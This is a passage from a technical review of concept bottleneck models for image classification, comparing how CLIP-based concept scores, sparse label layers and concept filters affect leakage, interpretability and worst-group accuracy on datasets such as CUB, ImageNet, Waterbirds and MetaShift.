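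The paper repeats the sampling ten times for each combination on the MonumAI and CUB datasets and a version of ImageNet with labeled object parts. MonumAI contains photographs of monuments, with architectural styles as classes and elements such as arches and domes as concepts. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is how often the images without the concept outscored those with it.

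| Dataset | First class, part visible | First class, part absent | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On ImageNet, changing the class lowers CLIP's score for a part by 4.4 points, and removing the part lowers it by 0.2. On CUB, removing the part makes no difference, and the failure rate is at chance. The score therefore mostly measures whether the image shows the kind of object that has the part.

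The test probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. A part is often missing because the photograph is a close-up of something else, and the paper notes that close-ups tend to raise the scores. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because a high score for a missing tail may come from the rest of the animal as well as from its surroundings.

### Splitting a score into object and context

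The same paper proposes a correction, CHILI, for versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Such an encoder cuts the image into patches and processes them in layers, each of which has several attention heads that gather information from the patches. The final image embedding is a sum of contributions, so its similarity S to a text is also a sum:

S = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i A_{i,l,h} + ε,

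where A_{i,l,h} is the contribution of patch i through head h in layer l, and ε collects the terms that don't pass through an attention head. For each head, these contributions form a map over the image.

CHILI first smooths each map with a median filter. This removes isolated patches with extreme values, which store information about the whole image and say little about their own location. It then gives each head a weight that reflects how well its map usually matches the concept's true outline, using training images with outlined parts:

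w_{l,h} = E[1 − exp(−α IoU)].

IoU is the area shared by the outline and the above-average part of the map, divided by the area they cover together. The constant α controls how fast the weight rises. The object score is the sum of all smoothed maps, each multiplied by its weight w, and the context score is the same sum with weights 1 − w.

Suppose α is 2 and two heads each contribute 6 points to the score for "webbed feet". The first head's overlap with the feet is always 0.5, which gives it a weight of 0.63, and the second head's is always 0.05, which gives it a weight of 0.10. The object score is then about 4.4 and the context score about 7.6. The weights are the same for every image, so a head that usually responds to feet keeps its high weight on a photograph where it responds to water.

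The paper repeats the comparison of images with and without the part, using only images from the class that normally has it. For each score, the table shows the area under the ROC curve (chance is 0.5) and the class accuracy of a concept bottleneck built on that score.

| Dataset | Detecting the part, full score | Detecting the part, object score | Class accuracy, full score | Class accuracy, object score |
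|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

The object score detects parts better than the full score on all three datasets, but it is still close to chance on CUB. It also locates parts slightly better. On ImageNet, it correctly classified 71.8% of pixels as belonging to the part or not, compared with 70.9% for the full score.

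The paper suggests that accuracy on CUB hardly changed because information about the object already dominated there. Alternatively, the object score may retain most of the context, which would fit its poor detection of parts. Testing on images with misleading backgrounds could distinguish these explanations, but none of the three datasets has such images. CHILI also requires outlines of the concepts in training images, which removes much of the convenience of text concepts.

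### Covering the part

Covering part of the bird avoids the problem with close-ups because it compares two versions of the same photograph. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of birds in CUB images and measured how much the concept predictions changed. Covering the tail should affect the prediction for tail color much more than covering the beak does. For Label-free CBM, the prediction changed by an average of 0.053 when the relevant part was covered and 0.052 when an unrelated part was covered. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* cites a similar result by Jeon and colleagues, in which Label-free CBM's scores kept 87–90% of their value when the concept's region was deleted.

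A bottleneck trained on human labels did little better, at 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated one. This need not conflict with the 53.0% in the background test, because the two experiments measure different things. A model could infer the color of the tail from the head, without using either the tail or the background. Its score for tail color would be misleading, but changing the background would not affect it.

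The labels encourage this behavior. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compares the usual species-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph and finds that they agree only about 82% of the time. They can differ because, for instance, a bird's legs are hidden or males and females look different. Yet the human-labeled bottlenecks in the study match the species-level labels about 95% of the time, which they could hardly do without inferring some concepts from the species.

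The study also trains a model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so one can see exactly where the score comes from. With species-level labels, the patch was near the correct part for 80% of the head concepts tested but only 18% of the body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict other parts. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. Restricting the model to small patches therefore did not ensure that it used the right ones.

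### Concept labels from foundation models

A model trained without any human concept labels depends on the quality of machine-made ones. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared human and machine-made labels on Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects, 42 concepts), CelebA (celebrity portraits, 39 concepts) and CUB. Every model used the dataset's own list of concepts, so any difference in concept quality came from the scores, not the choice of texts.

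The first check was whether the labels were accurate. On CelebA, CLIP's labels had a precision of 58% and a recall of 65%. On Shapes3d both were around 30%, perhaps because computer-drawn images differ from CLIP's training data. Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall on CUB, but only 18% precision on Shapes3d.

Precision and recall figures vary with how they are measured. For a small version of LLaVA, Debole and colleagues report 92% precision and 66% recall on the CUB attributes. For a larger version, Kim and colleagues found 21% precision and 92% recall on the same attributes in Waterbirds. Differences in prompts and averaging may explain part of the gap.

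The next table compares the trained models. Debole and colleagues treat PCBM and LaBo as equivalent because both apply the label layer directly to CLIP's scores. Concept quality and leakage are both scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Quality, Shapes3d | Quality, CelebA | Quality, CUB | Leakage, Shapes3d | Leakage, CelebA | Leakage, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with human labels | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
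| LaBo | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The paper says it measures concept quality by the area under the ROC curve, but some of its values are far below 0.5, which would mean that the scores rank images backwards. A measure based on precision and recall would give such low values for rare concepts, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The models trained on human labels have clearly better concept scores on all three datasets. This difference is again hard to see in the class predictions, where Label-free CBM scored 0.96 on Shapes3d and the human-labeled bottleneck scored 0.99.

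To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues order the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to the number of concepts k, they train two linear classifiers to predict the class, one from the model's scores for the first ℓ concepts and one from the true labels. The difference between their F1 scores, a measure that combines precision and recall, is gap_ℓ. Leakage is

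LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score with true labels, so that the maximum is 1. A high value means that concepts which should reveal little about the class reveal a lot.

The near-zero leakage of the CLIP-based models on CUB is the main counterevidence in these experiments, but it may be due more to the reference classifier than to the scores. With CUB's usual species-level labels, a reference classifier given the true labels can look up the species, and noisy CLIP scores have little chance of beating it. The measure also covers only information about the class. CUB's photographs have natural backgrounds, and the test doesn't check whether the scores contain information about them, so the result is compatible with the 72.8% that Kim and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

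## Experiments that vary the sparsity of the label layer

Probes of the concept scores do not test the label layer, and a sparse label layer might use too few scores to pick up much of the background information in them. Researchers credit sparsity with shortening explanations and limiting leakage, and some hope that it also makes a model more robust to misleading backgrounds. The experiments clearly support the claim that sparsity shortens explanations and partly support the claim that it limits leakage. The evidence on robustness is indirect, and most of it can be explained in other ways.

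### The cost in accuracy

Wong and colleagues ran the first large experiments in 2021, using ordinary networks whose features have no names. Their dense and sparse label layers use the same frozen features, so the two models differ only in the weights of that layer.

They measured the accuracy of each layer with all its weights, and again without the k largest weights for each class. The table gives accuracies in percent. Places-10 has ten kinds of scene, so chance accuracy is 10%. The last three tasks have two classes each and use BERT, a language model.

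| Task | k | Dense layer | Dense, largest k removed | Sparse layer | Sparse, largest k removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.0 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 10.8 |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film-review sentiment | 5 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Insulting comments | 5 | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 50.0 |

The loss in accuracy from sparsity ranges from about one point on toxic comments and film reviews to six points on Places-10. On insulting comments, the sparse layer is more accurate than the dense one.

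With only its five largest-weight features, the dense sentiment layer reaches 53.1% accuracy, barely above chance, and removing those features lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing the largest weights to delete a spurious cue from such a layer might change very little, because many smaller weights could carry the same information, whereas a sparse layer has few other weights that could do so.

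### Whether people can use the shorter list

Wong and colleagues changed only the weights, so their studies with people are the cleanest test of whether sparsity helps a reader. Crowdworkers guessed the model's choice from five of its features. They did better with the sparse layer whether or not the correct image belonged to the class in question, so they were not simply recognizing the object.

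Sparse layers also made it easier to predict how an edit would change the model's output. The researchers took film reviews that the model had rated positive and, in each, picked a feature that one of the words activated. They then replaced that word with one that pushed the feature the other way, for example changing "likable" to "irritating". The swap reversed the prediction 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one.

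The same approach worked on photographs, where it also exposed spurious cues. Crowdworkers had identified a chain-link fence as a background pattern for the class "ballplayer", and water as one for "snorkel". Adding these patterns to pictures of other things consistently made the sparse model predict those classes, and sometimes made the dense model do so too. A layer with a few dozen features per class can therefore still depend on the background strongly enough to give a wrong answer. The result doesn't show that the dense layer relies less on the background, because the researchers chose the patterns by inspecting features that the sparse layer used.

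In another experiment, more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors disappeared when the researchers set a single feature to zero for each image. Crowdworkers, who were not told the true or predicted class, then judged whether a picture representing that feature matched the photograph. They said yes in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.1% of cases, they also considered it a better match than the top feature of the correct class. The model had therefore usually responded to something visible in the photograph, such as the red tips that led to one error involving maracas. The experiment did not test a dense model for comparison, and it covers only errors that one feature could explain.

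### Sparse layers on named concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues applied the same solver to text concepts, choosing the penalty so that each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights. This leaves between 0.7% and 15% of the label layer's weights non-zero, depending on the number of concepts. They also fitted sparse layers with the same number of non-zero weights per class directly to the unnamed features of the same encoders.

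| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed features, dense layer | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Unnamed features, sparse layer | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free CBM, sparse layer | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

On CUB and ImageNet, a sparse label layer on the encoder's unnamed features reduces accuracy only slightly. The encoder had already learned the same classes and probably has a few suitable features for each. On the other datasets, the encoder was trained for a different task, and a sparse layer on its raw features reduces accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Text concepts do better there, presumably because GPT-3 wrote them for those classes. A concept list can therefore make a sparse model more accurate, but this comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the objects or from their usual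 surroundings.

The sparse ImageNet layer has 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million. That is too many to read in full, but a person can check the 35 or so for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues used this to correct mistakes by hand. They looked for errors in which the concept scores seemed right but the weights did not, picked a concept that separates the two classes, raised its weight for the correct class and lowered it by the same amount for the wrong one. For example, they used "a green color" to change a prediction from "cricket" to "grasshopper". Five such edits changed ten weights, corrected the predictions for 38 validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong. Overall accuracy rose only from 71.98% to 72.02%, but accuracy on the ten classes involved rose by about four points. The edits fix confusions between similar classes on ordinary images, and some may strengthen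 a spurious cue, since not all grasshoppers are green.

### Comparing models at the same sparsity

The accuracies of concept models are hard to compare when one uses five concepts per class and another uses thousands. A dense layer can recover nearly everything in the image embedding, even from random concepts, so the model with more weights may be more accurate because it leaks more information from the embedding. Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) to remove this advantage. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to inspect easily, and the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

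Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5, followed by the average. All models use the same version of CLIP as their image encoder. The random model uses between 512 and 4,096 untrained random directions as its concepts, depending on the dataset.

| Concept scores | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6 / 77.5 | 29.5 / 47.2 | 25.4 / 40.1 | 18.0 / 39.6 |
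| LaBo | 78.7 / 82.1 | 44.8 / 55.2 | 42.0 / 59.3 | 24.3 / 45.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1 / 85.4 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 52.9 / 62.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 / 88.6 | 65.7 / 66.5 | 60.4 / 66.0 | 59.7 / 62.7 |

VLG-CBM loses the least accuracy when the label layer is allowed fewer weights per class. Random concepts lose the most on every dataset except CUB, where LaBo and Label-free CBM lose more. On ImageNet, the model with random concepts drops from an average of 39.6% to 18.0%, and VLG-CBM from 62.7% to 59.7%. This is the main evidence that sparsity limits leakage. With five weights per class, a label layer can no longer combine hundreds of meaningless scores into a good classifier, so accuracy depends more on the individual scores.

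High accuracy with a sparse label layer still does not show that the concept scores match their names. Five random directions per class give 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 18.0% on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. Training the label layer selects these directions from a large pool because they happen to separate the classes. LaBo, which like PCBM uses CLIP's scores without further training, beats random directions by only about six points on ImageNet.

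A low NEC is an even weaker safeguard when the encoder has already learned the classes. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test on CUB with a network trained to recognize the 200 species. At an NEC of 5, random concepts reached 68.9%, beating the named concepts of Label-free CBM (53.5%) but not those of VLG-CBM (75.8%). The network has probably grouped its embeddings by species, so almost any direction separates some species from others. On ImageNet, random concepts reached 41.5% with an encoder trained on ImageNet, compared with 18.0% with CLIP.

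VLG-CBM's lead may also owe something to leakage, since some of its machine-made concept labels are close to class labels.

Comparing models at equal NEC is not entirely fair to every design either. Srivastava and colleagues included the method of Yan and colleagues, which has a small concept list and a dense label layer. To give it an NEC of 5, they had to cut the list to five concepts shared by all classes, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.8%. The other models also had five concepts per class, but those concepts could differ across the 1,000 classes.

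### Short explanations can still be wrong

Limiting a model to five concepts makes its explanation complete, which is an advantage over listing the five largest weights of a dense layer, but the concepts may still be unsuitable. Srivastava and colleagues retrained the older models at an NEC of 5 and looked at the results for individual birds. For one bird, LaBo's most important concept was "closely related to the goldfinch", and the list also included the negation of a phrase about living in Alaska and Canada, neither of which is visible in a photograph. For another bird, Label-free CBM's largest contribution was the absence of a brown and white color scheme.

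Negations like this one are common in Label-free CBM. On CUB, absent concepts made up 23.1% of its five largest contributions, compared with 0.56% of VLG-CBM's. Sparsity alone probably does not explain the difference, because the two models also learn their concepts differently, and Label-free CBM still relied on absent concepts at an NEC of 5.

The same problem affects the survey in which Srivastava and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare explanations. The workers scored VLG-CBM against another model on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference, with three ratings for each of 200 images. The average was 3.33 against Label-free CBM and 3.38 against the method of Yan and colleagues. The workers saw five concepts from each model, so this small preference reflects which concepts the models used, not a shorter list.

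### Fewer concepts for each image

A model with few concepts per class can still use thousands across all classes. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) therefore count a concept as active for an image if its score is non-zero and it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. By this count, VLG-CBM used an average of 3,019 concepts per ImageNet image, even with an NEC of 5.

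The number of concepts needed to explain a prediction depends on the question. Explaining why the model chose "gull" over "tern" requires only the concepts with weights for those two classes, about ten in all, but explaining why it chose "gull" over every other class may require all 3,019.

UCBM finds its concepts by breaking the network's activations into a small set of recurring directions, which it shows to the user as image crops instead of words. The best version of its gate subtracts learned offsets from the concept scores, then keeps only the k highest for each image. With k = 42 out of 3,000 concepts, the model reached 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% without the gate and 80.9% for the original network. On CUB, the gate kept about a third of the 200 concepts and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. On Places365, it kept 9% of 1,825 concepts and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

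As with VLG-CBM, random concepts can be used to test for leakage. When Schrodi and colleagues lowered k, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high with the discovered ones. Limiting the concepts per image thus has much the same effect as limiting them per class. But the discovered directions come from the network's own activations, so they would include a direction for water if water were common in the images. The test therefore shows that a few discovered directions summarize an image well, but not that they describe the object.

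In a user study, ten people with a background in machine learning each compared 20 pairs of explanations from UCBM and Label-free CBM. They preferred UCBM's in about two thirds of cases and Label-free CBM's in about 15%. Both models showed five concepts, with words and example images for each, so the preference was not due to the number of concepts shown.

The preference likely arose because Label-free CBM often listed things that were not in the picture. Schrodi and colleagues checked the five most important concepts in 11 examples.

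| Model | Visible concepts, 7 correct predictions | Visible concepts, 4 wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| UCBM | 31 of 35 | 18 of 20 |
| Label-free CBM | 12 of 35 | 2 of 20 |
| VLG-CBM | 15 of 35 | 1 of 20 |

Label-free CBM misclassified a photograph of a broom near a lake as a flute, and its concepts included "mellow, flute-like sound". VLG-CBM classified the same broom as a knot, partly on the basis of the concept "Mexican food". The visibility judgments are the authors' own and cover only a handful of examples, so the exact shares mean little. But most of the concepts behind VLG-CBM's predictions were absent from the image, even though the model had only five weights per class. Visible concepts can also be spurious, and this count would miss a model that correctly detects a beach and uses it to classify the bird as a gull.

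### L1 on descriptions under distribution shift

In *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning*, Feng, Bair and Kolter (2023) make the most direct case that sparsity improves robustness. They ask GPT-3 for descriptions of each class and combine each description with the class name, as in "cats which has pink tongue". For each class, they also average the embeddings of seven phrases that contain the class name but no GPT-3 description, such as "a photo of the large cat". For ImageNet this gives 6,804 text embeddings, or about seven per class. CLIP scores each image against all of them, and logistic regression with an L1 penalty predicts the class from the scores.

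They argue that such scores change less than image embeddings when the kind of picture changes. A sketch of a cat and a photograph of a cat have very different pixels, but both show pointed ears. Let F be the image embedding, Z the description scores, Y the class and A the dataset an image comes from. A good representation should have high mutual information with the class, I(Z; Y), and low mutual information with the dataset, I(Z; A), because it then separates the classes without identifying the source of the image. Since Z is computed from F, neither quantity can exceed its counterpart for F. They hope that I(Z; A) is much lower than I(F; A), while I(Z; Y) is almost as high as I(F; Y).

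Feng and colleagues estimated these quantities on CIFAR-10 and two later test sets made to resemble it, and found this pattern. The scores also appeared to contain much less information about the input image. By a known bound, this should reduce the gap between training and test accuracy.

The rank argument casts doubt on this explanation. If the text embeddings span the embedding space, F can be computed exactly from Z, so the two must contain the same information, including about the dataset. CLIP's embeddings have 512 entries here, so the 6,804 ImageNet texts almost certainly span the space. The same would be true on CIFAR-10 with 100 descriptions per class, as in one of the paper's side experiments. A lower estimate would then mean only that the information is harder for the estimator to extract. That could still help in practice, since a classifier trained on few images tends to use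 what is easy to extract. But this difficulty is a property of the descriptions, and the L1 penalty has no role in producing it under the argument.

The main experiment trains on 1 to 32 ImageNet images per class. The comparison model is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the image embedding with a penalty on squared weights. Both are tested without further training on five other datasets with ImageNet classes: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), photographs selected because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), and household objects photographed at unusual angles and in varied rooms (ObjectNet). The last two columns give the average over these five datasets.

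| Training images per class | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, L1 on descriptions | Shifted datasets, linear probe | Shifted datasets, L1 on descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 40.6% | 24.2% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 63.2% | 38.8% | 48.5% |
| 16 | 67.6% | 71.4% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| 32 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 49.4% | 56.4% |

The sparse model is more accurate than the linear probe in every comparison, and its higher general accuracy does not fully explain its advantage on the shifted datasets. With 16 images per class, it is about as accurate on ImageNet as the linear probe with 32, but more than four points better on the shifted datasets. On ObjectNet, the dataset most relevant to misleading backgrounds, it leads by 5.5 points with 32 images per class.

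However, the two models differ in both their inputs and their penalties. The experiment includes neither a squared penalty on the description scores nor an L1 penalty on the embeddings, so its results don't show whether sparsity caused the gain. The paper also does not report how many nonzero weights per class the L1 penalty left.

The class names in the descriptions are a more likely cause. CLIP can classify images from the names alone, with no further training. Using the names and descriptions with fixed weights, Feng and colleagues got 69.5% on ImageNet and 59.0% on the shifted datasets. The sparse model starts with CLIP's scores for the descriptions as inputs, while the linear probe has to learn every class from scratch. The selected descriptions also suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the names. On CIFAR-10, the three highest-weighted descriptions for horses include having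 "temperament" and "intelligence", and those for airplanes include having overhead storage bins. None of these would be visible in a small photograph of a horse or an airplane, so the scores probably depend on the words "horses" and "airplanes".

A further experiment supports this explanation. Feng and colleagues averaged each trained classifier's weights with those of an untrained classifier based on class names, in varying proportions, which gave the linear probe access to the names too. With 32 images per class, the highest average accuracy on the shifted datasets was 59.8% for the sparse model and 59.5% for the linear probe. At an ImageNet accuracy of about 74.2%, the figures were 59.3% and 58.3%. Most of the seven-point gap had disappeared, although the two models still had different penalties.

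Training on the labels made the sparse model less robust. With 32 images per class, L1 selection raised ImageNet accuracy by about four points over the fixed weights but lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets by nearly three. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell from 54.6% to 49.2%. The fixed weights are also sparse, since each class uses only its own seven or so descriptions, but with L1 selection the training images determined which descriptions counted and by how much.

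The researchers also used the sparse pattern as a starting point for further training of the image encoder, keeping the zero weights at zero. After averaging with untrained weights, this beat ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted datasets by 0.9 points with one image per class, 0.7 with two and 0.6 with four. On ObjectNet, it was 0.4 points better with one image per class but slightly worse with two and four.

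### Sparsity and the worst group

Higher average accuracy on sketches or new photographs does not guarantee higher worst-group accuracy. A model can improve on all five shifted datasets and still classify waterbirds on land as landbirds, because none of these datasets deliberately pairs a class with a misleading background.

Srivastava and colleagues report one result on Waterbirds. They appear to have tested models built for the ordinary CUB photographs on Waterbirds images, to check whether VLG-CBM generalizes as well as the network it is based on. On CUB, VLG-CBM scored 75.79% at an NEC of 5, and the original network scored 76.70%. On Waterbirds, both scored 69.83%, so restricting each class to five concepts made no difference to average accuracy on the pasted backgrounds. The paper does not break the figures down by background, and if the models were trained on ordinary photographs, their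 training data lacked the 95% correlation that makes Waterbirds difficult.

Schrodi and colleagues tested UCBM on twelve kinds of image distortion, such as noise, blur and rotation, and found it about as robust as the original network. UCBM also relied on texture over shape to a similar degree. They expected this, because the frozen encoder passes its biases on to any layer built on top of it. On laptop computers, the least accurate ImageNet class, UCBM got 20% right and the original network 16%, a difference of two of the 50 test images in that class. When Schrodi and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on the label layer, they measured only overall accuracy, which fell as the penalty grew.

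The toxic-comment study by Wong and colleagues comes closer to testing a known spurious cue. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment made the sparse layer misclassify it more often than the dense layer did. But Wong and colleagues chose the word by inspecting the sparse layer, and the examples they print were already close to the decision threshold, so selection may explain part of the difference.

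None of these experiments varies only the strength of the L1 penalty and reports worst-group accuracy. Such a test would take little work, because a single run of GLM-SAGA on CLIP's concept scores for Waterbirds produces 100 label layers that differ only in the penalty, and the test images already have background labels. If one strong background concept dominates, as in the two-concept example, worst-group accuracy should hardly change as the penalty increases, until the penalty is strong enough to remove that concept too. If the model instead relies on many weak background cues, worst-group accuracy should rise as the penalty removes them.

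## Accuracy on datasets with misleading backgrounds

Comparisons of whole models include worst-group accuracy, but the models differ in much more than the sparsity of their label layers. On Waterbirds, PCBM and Label-free CBM have lower worst-group accuracy than an ordinary network. Later bottleneck models do better, but they also compute concept scores differently.

### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

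Researchers often compare results against two methods that don't use concepts. These methods show what accuracy is possible with background labels for some or all of the images.

Where ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, Group DRO solves

min_θ max_g E_g[loss(θ; x, y)],

where θ stands for the network's weights and E_g is the average over group g. Sagawa and colleagues give each group an importance q_g, and these values sum to 1. Each training step raises the importance of the sampled image's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the values, and then updates the network in proportion to q_g. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence.

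Group DRO works well only if something prevents the network from fitting every training image, because a perfect fit leaves almost no loss in any group. With standard settings, it reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds. Stopping training early raised this to 86.0%. Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant, to give small groups priority. With this adjustment and a wider search over settings, they reached 91.4%. Later papers quote either 86.0% or 91.4%.

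*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR). On Waterbirds, DFR refits the last layer on images in which all four combinations of bird type and background are equally common. About 500 validation images were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

The new layer has an L1 penalty, and without it worst-group accuracy was only 87.7%. This is direct evidence that an L1 penalty can help the worst group, but the conditions were unusual. The layer has 2,048 unnamed inputs and only about 500 training images, so the penalty mostly prevents overfitting. The images are also balanced, so the background does not help predict the label, as it would for a label layer trained on the skewed Waterbirds images.

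DFR still reached 88.7% with an encoder that had never been trained on Waterbirds. This setup resembles a post-hoc bottleneck, which also puts a linear layer on a frozen encoder. Worst-group accuracy can also be high with a CLIP encoder. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% for AFR, a variant of DFR that gives extra weight to images with high losses. But a model with a high score may still rely on the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy and still leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

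### Bird-only concepts on Waterbirds

Kim and colleagues compared PCBM and Label-free CBM with their own bottleneck, in which a ResNet-50 learns to predict the language model LLaVA's yes-or-no answers about each concept and a four-layer network predicts the class from the predicted answers. The average accuracies in the table weight the four groups by their shares of the training data.

| Model | Concept list | Worst group | Average |
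|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 112 CUB attributes | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 370 bird features from GPT-3 | 55.0% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-labeled bottleneck | 112 CUB attributes | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| LLaVA-labeled bottleneck | 370 bird features from GPT-3 | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| LLaVA-labeled bottleneck | 428 concepts from its own pipeline | 83.2% | 94.2% |
| Human-labeled bottleneck | 112 CUB attributes | 85.0% | 98.4% |
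| Group DRO | none | 91.4% | 93.5% |

Ordinary training reached 72.6% accuracy on the worst group. PCBM and Label-free CBM fell well short, even though their concept lists describe only the birds. Keeping backgrounds off the concept list was therefore not enough to make these models robust.

Low worst-group accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model uses the background. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, so a model with weak information about the birds might classify most waterbirds as landbirds on any background. PCBM's average accuracy of 91.7% shows that this can't be the whole explanation. If its worst group, at 31.6%, is waterbirds on land, PCBM needed at least 66% on waterbirds on water to reach that average, even if it classified every landbird correctly. If the worst group is landbirds on water, it needed at least 92% on landbirds on land. Either way, PCBM was at least 34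 points more accurate on the same type of bird when the background was the usual one. The same calculation is inconclusive for Label-free CBM because its average is lower.

The LLaVA-labeled bottleneck did far better than PCBM with the same concept lists, so the lists can't explain the difference. But it also uses a different encoder, trained on Waterbirds images, and a nonlinear label predictor. Kim and colleagues attribute PCBM's result partly to biases in CLIP. This is consistent with their background probe, which predicted land or water from PCBM's scores with 72.8% accuracy.

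LLaVA has biases of its own. When asked directly whether each picture showed a waterbird or a landbird, it got only 4% of the landbirds on water right. Asking about one feature at a time seems to avoid much of this bias, even though many of the individual answers are wrong. But labeling 5,914 images for 428 concepts this way took 295 hours on two graphics cards.

### A filter based on keywords

The pipeline's filter for spurious concepts removed 16 of the 444 concepts, leaving 428. LLaVA describes every training image in one sentence, GPT-3 extracts keywords from these descriptions, and the filter drops every concept that closely resembles a keyword strongly correlated with the class.

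On Waterbirds, the landbird class correlated with "tree" (0.58), "perched" (0.50) and "bamboo" (0.27), and the waterbird class with "water" (0.46), "beach" (0.27) and "ship" (0.26). These are mostly the backgrounds that Sagawa and colleagues pasted in, so the filter can find a cue that nobody specified in advance. But correlation with the class doesn't show whether a concept describes the background or the bird. "Seagull" and "duck" also correlated with the waterbird class, and the 16 dropped concepts included "a perching posture" and "a green body color" as well as "a beach or ocean scene".

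Kim and colleagues also tested the models on two datasets of ordinary photographs. In their version of MetaShift, the training images show cats on beds and sofas, and dogs with benches and bikes. The test images show both animals with shelves. ImageNet-Opener contains can openers and letter openers, and most of the can openers in the training images appear with a can. The table gives the paper's reported accuracy for the worst group in each dataset, which is dogs for MetaShift and can openers without a can for ImageNet-Opener.

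| Model | MetaShift | ImageNet-Opener |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| Group DRO | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.1% | 82.5% |
| PCBM | 71.4% | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-labeled bottleneck | 78.0% | 90.0% |

PCBM beats ordinary training by nine points on MetaShift. A good choice of concepts is unlikely to explain the gain, because the concept list contained no furniture but included "loyal friend", "gossip" and "fleas". CLIP had probably learned to tell cats from dogs in many settings before it saw these images. Bell and colleagues' results also make the gain weaker evidence of robustness than the same gain on Waterbirds would be.

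On ImageNet-Opener, PCBM had only three concepts, "sharp", "knife" and "opener", which explains its poor result.

The filter accounts for less than half of the new model's lead on MetaShift. It removed "leash", "a cat bed" and "a cat toy". With a stricter threshold for calling a keyword correlated, it removed nothing, and worst-group accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.2%, still almost four points above PCBM.

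### The can opener and the can

In the Label-free CBM model for ImageNet-Opener, the two concepts with the highest weights for can openers are "a small, handheld tool" and "a can". For letter openers they are "a long, thin blade" and "a pen". These weights make it easy to see that the model relies partly on objects that appear alongside the openers. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the model misclassifies a can opener pictured without a can and correctly classifies one pictured with a can.

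Label-free CBM correctly classified 82.5% of the images of can openers without a can, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary network. A high weight on a spurious concept shows that the model uses the concept, but not how many images it will get wrong when the concept is absent. The ordinary network may depend on the can even more, but it has no concept weights that would reveal this.

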